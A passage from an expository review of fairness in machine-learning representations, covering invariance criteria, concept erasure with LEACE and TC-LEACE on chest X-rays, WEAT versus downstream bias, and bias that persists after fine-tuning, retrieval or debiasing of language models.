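Parikh and colleagues distinguish marginal invariance, which requires $Z$ to have the same distribution in every group, from class-conditional invariance, which requires this only among people with the same label. Under class-conditional invariance, the vectors of sick men must be distributed like those of sick women, and the vectors of healthy men like those of healthy women. Any decision based on $Z$ alone inherits whichever property $Z$ has, so marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity and class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds.

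A short calculation shows why the two criteria conflict. If a program has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$ in every group, it selects

$$\pi_a t+(1-\pi_a)f=f+\pi_a(t-f)$$

of group $a$. The selection rates of two groups then differ by $t-f$ times the difference in prevalence. They can be equal only if the prevalences are equal or if $t=f$, in which case the program selects sick and healthy people at the same rate and is useless.

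Calibration by group conflicts with both marginal and class-conditional invariance. Under marginal invariance, every group has the same average score, so if prevalences differ, that average must be wrong for at least one group. The program that invited 75% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants of each sex satisfies class-conditional invariance, but 45 of the 49 men it invited (92%) were qualified, compared with 30 of the 36 women (83%). If the only score is whether an applicant was invited, no single probability of being qualified is right for the invited applicants of both sexes.

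| Goal | Criterion it guarantees | Criteria it rules out when prevalences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | Demographic parity | Equalized odds, calibration by group |
| Class-conditional invariance | Equalized odds | Demographic parity, calibration by group |

The exclusions apply to programs whose predictions are informative, but a program that never errs can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration. Parikh and colleagues also note that invariance is stricter than the criteria. For example, calibrated scores can give groups equal error rates at one cut-off even though the groups' score distributions differ.

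Class-conditional invariance has another advantage when prevalences change. The distribution of $Z$ in a group is a mixture of the distributions for its positive and negative cases, weighted by prevalence. If a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same as before, the mixture changes while its two parts stay the same. In one test, Parikh and colleagues trained a program on data with equal prevalences and evaluated it on data with increasingly unequal ones. The gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal alignment, while the gap on equalized odds went from 0.05 to 0.03 with class-conditional alignment.

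Aligning the distributions of vectors for men and women with the same diagnosis can still hide real differences between patients. If sick men usually have a more severe form of the disease than sick women, alignment gives a severely ill man and a mildly ill woman the same vector. A doctor could then no longer read severity from the vector without knowing the patient's sex.

### Census records and chest X-rays

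To test these claims, Parikh and colleagues used five tabular datasets and CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. In Adult, a set of US census records, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the Dutch census, it is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation. The X-ray tasks are to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). In all four tasks, the attribute to remove is sex.

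Their main results come from data in which they had deleted half of the positive cases among women, which widened the natural difference in prevalence between the sexes. In the Adult training data, the share of women with high incomes fell from 11% to 6%, compared with 31% of men. In the Dutch data, the share of women with high-level occupations fell from 33% to 20%, compared with 62% of men. In the X-ray test sets after the deletion, 20.5% of the women's images and 30.9% of the men's showed edema, while 8.5% of the women's and 16.0% of the men's showed cardiomegaly.

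They aligned the vectors with fair normalizing flows, which use invertible networks to map the groups onto similar distributions. The table gives averages over three training runs at the strongest setting. The sex probe is the most successful of several classifiers. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far average scores lie from actual frequencies.

| Data | Alignment | Task AUC | Sex probe AUC | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
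|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Adult | Marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Adult | Class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Dutch | None | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema | None | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
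| Edema | Marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Edema | Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly | None | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cardiomegaly | Marginal | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly | Class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The Dutch data are the clearest case of erasure creating new unfairness. Before alignment, the program's error rates were nearly equal for men and women. Marginal alignment almost eliminated the gap in selection rates but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. The equalized-odds gap after marginal alignment was still 0.27 at the natural prevalences, so the deleted cases do not explain the increase. The increase also appeared when the researchers used a standard cut-off of 0.5 instead of one tuned to the data.

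The evidence from Adult is weaker because the direction of the change depends on the cut-off. Marginal alignment raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 at the tuned cut-off but lowered it from 0.39 to 0.06 at a cut-off of 0.5. Parikh and colleagues explain that at 0.5 the aligned program predicted a high income for very few people, which left little room for its predictions to differ between men and women. At the tuned cut-off, marginal alignment widened the gap in four of the five tabular datasets and narrowed it in the fifth, COMPAS, which contains records used to predict reoffending.

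The figures for class-conditional alignment on Adult are also uncertain. The paper's main results give an average equalized-odds gap of 0.08, but an appendix list of individual training runs for the same data condition gives gaps of 0.41 to 0.48. Another appendix table agrees with the main results. The run-by-run list may come from a different version of the experiment, but the paper does not explain the difference. For the Dutch data, the list gives 0.06 to 0.07 instead of 0.03. For marginal alignment, the list and the main results agree.

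Marginal alignment lowered the task AUC on the Dutch data from 0.90 to 0.71. When the researchers aligned only the program's final score, the AUC was 0.81, and the fairness gaps were similar to those after full alignment. More than half of the loss therefore came from aligning the whole representation, which is not necessary for parity in a single task. However, a publisher who doesn't know the task cannot align only the final score.

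### Why partial removal helped on the X-rays

On the X-rays, even marginal alignment roughly halved the equalized-odds gap. It worked better still at a medium setting, cutting the gap from 0.10 to 0.02 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.01 for cardiomegaly. Task AUC fell by less than 0.005 in both cases. Probes could still detect sex, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.65, and calibration worsened.

The formula for selection rates explains this pattern. For a classifier with an AUC of 0.84, $t-f$ is roughly 0.5 at a well-chosen cut-off. The edema prevalences differ by about 10 percentage points, so equal error rates require the selection rates to differ by about 5 points. Without alignment, they differed by 15 points. The medium setting reduced this difference to 7 points, which brought the program close to equalized odds. The strongest setting reduced it to 1 point, below the 5 points required, and the equalized-odds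 gap grew again to 0.05.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that a model should encode no more demographic information than it needs for accurate, robust and fair predictions. They consider weak alignment useful but advise against marginal invariance unless the prevalences are nearly equal. Their results support this advice for the tasks they tested, but how much demographic information a model needs depends on the fairness criterion.

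They also suggest that earlier studies found benefits from removing demographic information because the removal was incomplete. Adversarial training on the X-rays fits this explanation, since it left sex easy to detect (probe AUC of about 0.95) but the equalized-odds gap for edema was only 0.03. They did not rerun the earlier studies, though, so the explanation is only a plausible guess. Either way, a small fairness gap is poor evidence that a method has removed demographic information.

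Nearly complete removal was possible on the X-rays, but it reduced task performance much more. In an exploratory comparison at natural prevalence, with one training run for each of 51 configurations, Obliviator lowered the sex probe's score for edema from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.51, while the task AUC fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. None of the main configurations came as close to chance, so the main results concern approximate invariance. The study covers only classification, and the size of its fairness gaps depends on the cut-off.

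### Why global erasure leaks within a diagnosis

He and colleagues found the same conflict in a study of privacy. In the earlier chest X-ray example, a hospital shares vectors for diagnosing a collapsed lung ($Y$) but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube ($A$). After LEACE was applied, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They also proved that no linear method that equalises the overall means can avoid this while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis.

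Suppose that a linear score has the mean $g_1$ among patients with a collapsed lung and $g_0$ among the others, whether or not they have a tube. Such a score reveals nothing about the tube, on average, beyond what the diagnosis reveals. Its mean among patients with tube status $a$ is $g_0+\pi_a(g_1-g_0)$, so the means for patients with and without a tube differ by

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(g_1-g_0)$$

In their data, 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so this difference is $0.77(g_1-g_0)$. LEACE must reduce it to zero, so either $g_1=g_0$ and the score no longer separates the diagnoses, or the score must vary with tube status among patients with the same diagnosis.

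Under the second option, erasure keeps the distance between the diagnoses. If a score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, erasure must then lower the scores of everyone with a tube by 0.77.

| Patient | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 0 |

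Both averages are now 0.11, so the score satisfies LEACE's condition. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether a patient has a tube. Patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube have also become hard to tell apart from patients with neither.

The same thing happened with the real X-rays. When a linear classifier distinguished patients with a collapsed lung and a chest tube from patients with neither, LEACE lowered its AUC from 0.95 to 0.61. For patients with a collapsed lung but no tube, the AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. Having a chest tube is not usually a legally protected characteristic, but the argument applies to any attribute associated with the diagnosis.

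LEACE lowered the overall diagnostic AUC from 0.91 to 0.73 for a linear classifier but only from 0.92 to 0.90 for a small neural network, because it constrains only linear predictors. Perfect nonlinear erasure would not resolve the conflict either. He et al. also prove that if $Z$ is fully independent of $A$ but still informative about $Y$, and $A$ and $Y$ are associated, then $Z$ must contain information about $A$ among people with the same label.

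### Erasing within each label

The alternative that He and colleagues propose, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes only the association within each diagnosis. Let $q$ be the share of patients with a collapsed lung. For patients with diagnosis $y$, let $\mu_y$ be the average vector, $\rho_y$ the share with a tube, and $c_y$ the covariance between the vector and tube status. The overall covariance is then

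$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,A)=q\,c_1+(1-q)\,c_0+(\rho_1-\rho_0)\,q(1-q)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The last term exists because the diagnosis is associated with both the vector and the tube. LEACE makes the whole sum zero, so if the last term is nonzero, at least one of the first two must also be nonzero to cancel it. TC-LEACE instead sets $c_0$ and $c_1$ to zero and leaves the last term in place.

It uses LEACE's formula, except that the matrix $P$ now picks out the directions $Wc_0$ and $Wc_1$ instead of the single direction in which the rescaled vectors covary with $A$ overall. Fitting the edit requires people whose $Y$ and $A$ are both known, but the hospital can then apply it to every vector without knowing either. The edit makes the smallest mean squared change of any edit of the form $Z=MX+b$ that removes both covariances.

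| Measure on the chest X-rays | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis AUC, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis AUC, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube AUC within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube AUC without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE. The improvement also appeared among patients without tubes, so it does not come only from letting the classifier use the tube as a clue. Testing only whether the vectors reveal the tube overall would wrongly suggest that TC-LEACE leaks more, because it keeps information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis.

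An AUC of 0.767 within a diagnosis is still a serious leak for a hospital that wants to hide treatment history. Part of the leak occurs because TC-LEACE offers no guarantee against predictors that combine the vector's entries nonlinearly. Another part comes from estimation error, because each fit had only about 100 images that showed a tube without a collapsed lung. When the researchers fitted TC-LEACE on the vectors the hospital would release, a linear attacker's AUC was 0.50 and 0.48 within the two diagnoses. With LEACE fitted in the same way, it was 0.56 and 0.53.

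He and colleagues also tested a method that uses each patient's recorded tube status to subtract the average difference between the vectors of patients with and without tubes. This made the problem worse. With one medical model's vectors, a neural network's AUC for predicting tube status among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.80 to 0.95 after the edit. The average difference is partly due to diagnosis, so subtracting it from the vector of every patient with a tube increases the difference between patients who have the same diagnosis but different tube status.

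TC-LEACE did less well on photographs of celebrities. The 85 pairs of attributes ranged from unrelated ones to strongly associated ones, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of LEACE's loss in comparisons between people who differ in the hidden attribute. In the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not significant on the test the researchers had fixed in advance, after correction for multiple tests. This fits the theory, because the two goals conflict little when the task and attribute are barely related. TC-LEACE is therefore worth considering mainly when the association is strong and there are enough examples of every combination.

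### Shortcuts

Encoded attributes can still cause harm. A chest tube is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a classifier can score well by detecting tubes. It would then mostly find patients whom doctors have already treated and miss some who still need treatment. The original vectors showed signs of this. A linear classifier was better at identifying collapsed lungs with tubes (0.95) than without (0.89). Its score for collapsed lungs also predicted tubes slightly better than the true diagnosis did (AUC 0.909 versus 0.886).

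The same comparison gives a rough measure of how much information about sex an edema detector needs. He and colleagues show that the true label alone predicts a two-valued attribute with an AUC of

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12|\pi_1-\pi_0|$$

With edema prevalences of 20.5% and 30.9% in the two sexes, the diagnosis alone would predict sex with an AUC of 0.55. Parikh and colleagues' vectors predicted it with an AUC of 0.98, so they contained far more information about sex than the diagnosis required. Some of the excess may be legitimate, for example if the same disease looks different in men and women. But it also lets a classifier use sex as a shortcut, and class-conditional alignment removed much of it with almost no loss of accuracy.

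### When the labels are wrong

The calculations above count every departure from $Y$ as an error, which makes sense only if $Y$ is correct. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, warn that biased data can mislead audits as well as training. A program that satisfies a fairness constraint on biased data may still be unfair on unbiased data.

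In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose that 30 women are sick but doctors recorded only 10 of them. A program that selects the 30 sick people in each group makes no mistakes, but measured against the records it makes 20 errors, the minimum that the bound allows under demographic parity. It also appears to violate equalized odds, because it selects 22% of the women recorded as healthy and none of the men recorded as healthy. Class-conditional invariance would then be the wrong goal, since it groups the undiagnosed women with the healthy ones.

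If two groups have the same true prevalence and the records understate it in one of them, demographic parity may be closer to the truth than the labels are. So Parikh and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no reason to prefer marginal over class-conditional invariance. Sharma and colleagues cite several studies in which the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappears after accounting for bias in the data. They call a distribution "ideal" if the most accurate classifier for it is also exactly fair, however different errors are weighted. In their basic model, with two groups, two labels and normally distributed features, a distribution that is ideal for equality of opportunity must have the same prevalence in both groups. The demographic-parity bound is then zero, so their result does not contradict the bound.

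But biased labels do not by themselves justify marginal invariance. If the true prevalences are 30% for men and 20% for women, and the records show 30% and 10%, neither the labels nor demographic parity matches the true rates. Erasing sex also does not identify the women whom doctors missed. The vectors and recorded labels alone are not enough to determine how much of a difference in prevalence is real. For the X-rays, for instance, Parikh and colleagues counted blank labels as negative, so the recorded prevalences would be misleading if radiologists left edema unmentioned more often for one sex. An independent examination of a random sample of men and women could show how much of the recorded difference is real, and therefore how much demographic parity would actually reduce accuracy.

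## Does less bias in a representation mean fairer decisions?

Lowering a measure of bias in a representation sometimes makes decisions fairer. Removing all information about a protected attribute would guarantee demographic parity, but most methods remove only some of it or just lower a score such as WEAT. A lower score does not guarantee fairer decisions. How much it helps seems to depend on whether the score covers the associations the task uses, and on the data the final system learns from.

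### Changing the embeddings and checking the applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version. They knew of no research confirming that less bias in an embedding leads to less bias in the systems built on it, so they tested this.

They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, a similar program that also learns vectors for word fragments. They both reduced and increased the bias to get many data points. One method changed the training text by deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to reduce the bias, or some like "He was a talented housekeeper" to increase it. The other method, Attract-Repel, changed the finished vectors by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to reduce the bias, or the reverse to increase it. Both methods change which words are neighbours,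 whereas the methods Gonen and Goldberg criticised leave neighbours mostly unchanged.

The researchers then used each embedding, without further changes, to train systems for two tasks. The first task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in the earlier sentence about the nurse and the farmer. Its test set, WinoBias, compares sentences that match occupational stereotypes with sentences that contradict them. The second task was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each system, the researchers measured gaps in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the true-positive rate), and checked whether the gaps rose and fell with WEAT.

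No correlation held across tasks, languages and embeddings. For pronouns, the correlation was positive and moderate with word2vec but absent with fastText. The researchers suspect that fastText is harder to debias because words that share fragments influence each other's vectors. For English hate speech, higher WEAT scores went with larger recall gaps when the researchers had changed the vectors with Attract-Repel, but with smaller gaps when they had changed the text. In Spanish, they found no positive correlation overall for hate speech against women or migrants, though they had fewer data points.

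The choice of embedding program could reverse the direction of a bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing and should test applications directly.

### Measuring the same bias on both sides

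Part of the problem was that the two kinds of test often measured different things. One WEAT test compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations. An embedding can link mathematics with men without linking "nurse" with women, so a weak correlation between the two tests is not very surprising.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the application tests. For WinoBias, they ran WEAT on the occupations in its sentences and on "he", "him", "she" and "her". They used 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias.

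| Application test | Word lists for WEAT | Rank correlation with WEAT |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | Standard gender lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Occupations and pronouns from WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gaps by gender or race | Words from the hate-speech data | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The correlation for WinoBias is strong with both word2vec and fastText when the lists match, but for hate speech it stays weak. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the positions of single words in the embedding space are a poor guide to how a classifier will label whole tweets. In WinoBias, by contrast, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures.

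The strong correlation comes from the matched experiments, in which Katô and Miyao used the occupation words both to alter the embeddings and to measure them. It shows that moving "nurse" closer to "she" changes both scores together, but it is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank ready-made embeddings that haven't been altered this way.

Even when two measures are strongly correlated, one can also reach zero while the other doesn't. When WEAT was zero, the systems still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. The remaining gap may come from the text used to train the pronoun system, which has more male than female pronouns and more often refers to men by their profession. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, even where the two agree best.

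### Does mitigation survive further training?

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Fine-tuning changes the model's vectors, so it could undo earlier debiasing. Two studies of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, seem to have conflicting results on how often this happens.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed the model before fine-tuning in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. In some versions they subtracted a bias subspace from the word vectors, much as hard debiasing does. In others they added random noise, or skipped the general training and started from random weights. They then fine-tuned every version to predict occupations from Bias in Bios biographies with the pronouns removed, or to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

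The changes had little effect on the gaps in occupation prediction. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". The model that started from random weights had nearly the same pattern of gaps across the 28 occupations as the ordinary model (a correlation of 0.93). It had seen no text except the biographies, so they were enough to produce the pattern.

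Steed and colleagues also estimated the two influences with a regression. For occupation $y$, let $b_y$ be the original model's preference for "she" over "he" in sentences about that occupation, and $s_y$ the share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data. Leaving out some control terms, they fitted

$$\log\frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}}=k_0+k_1b_y+k_2s_y$$

where TPR is the true-positive rate. Increasing the share of "she" biographies by 10% went with a 6.5% higher ratio. Reducing $b_y$ by 0.3, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5%.

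Balancing the data is not necessarily enough. When Steed and colleagues used equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation, the gaps hardly changed. The share of women in an occupation seems to stand in for other differences in how people write about men and women.

The toxicity task shows that general training can matter too. Classifiers often flag harmless comments as toxic because they contain words such as "gay". Steed and colleagues deleted every comment with such words from the fine-tuning data. The ordinary model kept almost the same pattern of errors (correlation 0.93), while the old pattern disappeared in the model without general training (0.09). When the fine-tuning data contained no examples of a word, the ordinary model apparently relied on what it had learned in general training.

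Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found much the same with BERT. Neither changing the model beforehand nor balancing the biographies had much effect. But they also searched BERT's vectors for words close to "he" and "she", chose the 75 they judged most relevant, and deleted them from the biographies. This reduced the gap for every occupation in the ordinary model. So associations in the vectors can help find the words that cause unfair decisions, even when correcting the vectors does little.

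Jin, Barbieri and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a bias penalty, discarded its final layer, and fine-tuned it on another task without any penalty. For hate speech, they penalized the influence of words such as "Muslim", which they measured by how much removing the word changed the prediction.

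Their most reliable test for these words uses 77,000 sentences built from templates. For each group word, it takes the difference between the false-positive rate for sentences with that word and the overall rate. The score is the sum of these differences, ignoring sign, so lower is better. The data came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Earlier task → later task | Later task only | Both tasks, no penalty | Both tasks, penalty in the earlier one | Later task only, with penalty |
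|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

When both tasks used the same kind of data, the penalty's effect clearly carried over to the later task. Across datasets, most of the improvement came from training on a second hate-speech dataset. The penalty added only 1.8 and 1.4 points, which is small given how much results varied between runs. Applying a penalty in the later task itself always worked best.

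Jin and colleagues also trained a model to predict occupations while hiding gender from an adversary, and then fine-tuned it to resolve pronouns. Its WinoBias gap was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 for a model trained on the same two tasks without the adversary. But a model trained only to resolve pronouns had a gap of 8.0, so starting from the "debiased" model widened the gap. Trying to reduce two biases at once also gave uneven results. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing and that users may still need to test the final system.

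The studies' different designs explain much of their apparent disagreement. Steed and colleagues changed general associations, such as the one between "nurse" and "she", and then let the model learn a task without constraint. Jin and colleagues used a penalty to train the model not to rely on particular words while it learned a task, often one very similar to the later task. They also found that the penalty made the influence of group words less sensitive to small changes in the model's weights, so the first steps of later training were less likely to restore it. Steed and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with this, since both studies found that fine-tuning can partly override what a model learned before.

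### Evidence from newer language models

These studies used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and many people now adapt language models by writing instructions instead of fine-tuning them. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of adaptation in four models: two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, it measured how much more often a model chose the occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The model's choice was first taken to be the occupation it gave the higher probability as a continuation, and then its answer to a multiple-choice prompt.

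The two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. For other attributes, tested with a different set of questions, the lowest correlation for each ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. These results appear to reverse the findings of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. High correlations are less surprising here, though, because Sivakumar and colleagues put the same sentences to the same model in two formats rather than measuring the geometry of vectors. Sivakumar and colleagues also say that their results do not establish cause and effect.

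The correlation can also be high even when the bias has shrunk. If every occupation's score is halved, the correlation is still 1. In the larger Llama model, the multiple-choice prompt reduced the average size of the bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation was 0.94 and the order of the occupations was almost unchanged.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* gives more direct evidence because it changes the bias and then measures the decisions. It trains models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer and raises that of the other, with a penalty of $(p_{\text{women}}-p_{\text{men}})^2$ for any difference between them. Another penalty keeps the model's behaviour on neutral text close to the original.

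The researchers applied this to versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi, then used the models to predict credit risk, employment and income. In most settings, gender gaps in these predictions fell without a significant loss of accuracy. This held both when a separate classifier used the model's vectors and when the researchers fine-tuned the model itself. They chose the final version of each model for its accuracy, not its fairness, which makes the result more convincing. Also mitigating bias during the prediction task reduced the gaps further.

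This is good evidence that the conclusion of Steed and colleagues does not hold for every model and task. It also fits the findings of Katô and Miyao, since questions about loans and work resemble the decisions the models later made. It doesn't show that debiasing a model on one subject would make its decisions fairer on another.

### When a neutral component gives biased answers

Some systems combine a language model with an embedder, a smaller model that turns a question and a collection of documents into vectors and retrieves the document closest to the question. The language model then uses that document to guide its answer. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing only the embedder's bias.

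They used questions with many correct answers, such as who is a famous athlete, and scored each answer −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. All six language models in the main tests favoured men, with average scores between −0.51 and −0.67 when they had no documents. The embedder had a score of −0.25, based on whom the retrieved documents were about. Kim and colleagues trained 120 versions of it with different biases, half for gender and half for politics, and connected a selection of them to each language model. The bias of the answers followed a straight line:

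$$R=s\,E+L+\epsilon$$

Here $R$ is the bias of the whole system, $E$ is the bias of the embedder, and $L$ is the bias of the language model alone. The number $s$ measures how strongly the answers respond to the embedder's bias, and $\epsilon$ covers other effects of the documents, such as the effect of their quality.

Suppose, for illustration, that $L+\epsilon$ is −0.5 and $s$ is 0.8. A neutral embedder then leaves the answers at −0.5, or three men for every woman. To balance the answers, the embedder's score has to be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so it must retrieve documents about women roughly four times out of five. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the embedder that gave balanced answers was also usually biased in the opposite direction to the language model.

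The right amount of opposite bias in an embedder depends on the language model and the task. For example, the embedder affected answers less on political questions than on gender questions. A company that publishes an embedder therefore cannot make it fair for every system that might use it, even if the embedder scores as neutral.

The documents a model retrieves also affect how biased its answers are. According to *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), every model tested gave more gender-biased answers when it retrieved stereotyped documents and less biased ones when it retrieved documents that contradicted stereotypes. Even the largest and best-aligned models became substantially more biased with stereotyped documents, an effect that a test of the language model alone would miss.

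### Fairer decisions from biased vectors

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested the reverse, making a system's decisions fairer and then checking whether its vectors had changed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios after altering the biographies in one of three ways. Subsampling deletes biographies until each profession has as many men as women, oversampling repeats some biographies to reach the same balance, and scrubbing removes names and gendered words.

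To measure bias in the decisions, they calculated the gap between women's and men's true-positive rates for each profession, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in the profession. A high correlation means that the classifier tends to identify women's professions correctly more often in female-dominated fields, and men's more often in male-dominated ones. The correlation doesn't measure how large the gaps are.

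To measure bias in the vectors, they used a probe but scored it by compression instead of accuracy. Imagine sending someone the gender of $n$ people, half of them women. Without further information, this takes one bit per person. If the receiver has the people's vectors, a probe can learn from the labels already sent and predict the next ones, and good predictions make those labels cheaper to send. Compression is the ratio of the two costs:

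$$\text{compression}=\frac{n}{-\sum_{i}\log_2 p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to person $i$'s actual gender, before seeing it. The first few labels cost a full bit each. With a compression of 4, sending 1,000 labels takes 250 bits. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well gets a lower score than one that learns quickly, even if both end up equally accurate. Compression therefore measures how easily gender can be extracted.

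Orgad and colleagues then froze each fine-tuned model, so that its vectors could no longer change, and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies.

| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Compression | Correlation with share of women | Same, with new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
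| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling made the decisions much less stereotyped, but gender remained almost as easy to extract as before, and most of the stereotyping returned with the new layer. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The final layer had learned to rely less on gender, but its input vectors still contained it.

In another experiment, they left RoBERTa's weights unchanged, so its vectors stayed the same, and trained only a final layer on the subsampled biographies. The correlation was just 0.15. Decisions based on a representation with a high bias score can therefore show little of that bias. The score can also be high for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. An untrained RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the model fine-tuned on the original biographies. Its vectors presumably still reflected which words were in the text,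 including "he" and "she".

The success of subsampling is hard to reconcile with Steed and colleagues' finding that balancing the biographies barely helped. Their biographies no longer contained pronouns, while those that Orgad and colleagues balanced still did. Balanced data may teach a classifier to ignore obvious signs of gender but not subtler ones. The two studies also scored the gaps differently, and neither tested whether the pronouns or the scoring explained the conflicting results.

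A version of WEAT for language models gave nearly the same score to all four models in the table, and compression was a better guide. For pronouns, differences in compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the WinoBias gap, compared with 25% for that version of WEAT. But for occupations, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the correlation with the share of women, and 30% once the models had new final layers.

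How easily gender can be extracted from a representation is also an imperfect guide to how much bias will return. With new final layers, the scrubbed and subsampled models had almost the same correlation (0.71 and 0.70), although gender was about twice as easy to extract from the subsampled one. The correlation changed least in the scrubbed model, mainly because scrubbing had hardly reduced it in the first place. Some of the bias removed by subsampling did not return. On a measure related to calibration by group, the subsampled model scored 1.32 with its new layer, compared with 9.70 for the model fine-tuned on the original biographies.

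Still, the experiment identifies a practical risk. A company might fine-tune a model on balanced data, confirm that its decisions are fair and publish the model. An employer who then trains a new final layer on past hiring records could restore the bias without knowing it. High compression is a reason to suspect this in advance, but the more direct check is to train a new final layer on uncorrected data, as Orgad and colleagues did, and measure its decisions before anyone reuses the model.

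## What remains after large language models are debiased?

Companies usually train large language models to avoid biased answers before releasing them, and many of these models do well on tests with direct questions about social groups. Less direct tests still reveal stereotyped associations, and adding ordinary details to a hiring prompt can bring back unequal decisions. Researchers have reduced these gaps between groups by editing the models' activations. In one 2025 experiment, the remaining gaps averaged less than 2.5 percentage points, but a similar edit in smaller models left much more bias and failed when the prompt changed.

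### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three existing bias tests. In one of them, for example, GPT-4 reads about a Black and a White person who are both unemployed, and must say which of them didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The text doesn't answer such questions, and in 98% of cases GPT-4 correctly replied that there was not enough information. It also showed little difference between groups on the other two tests.

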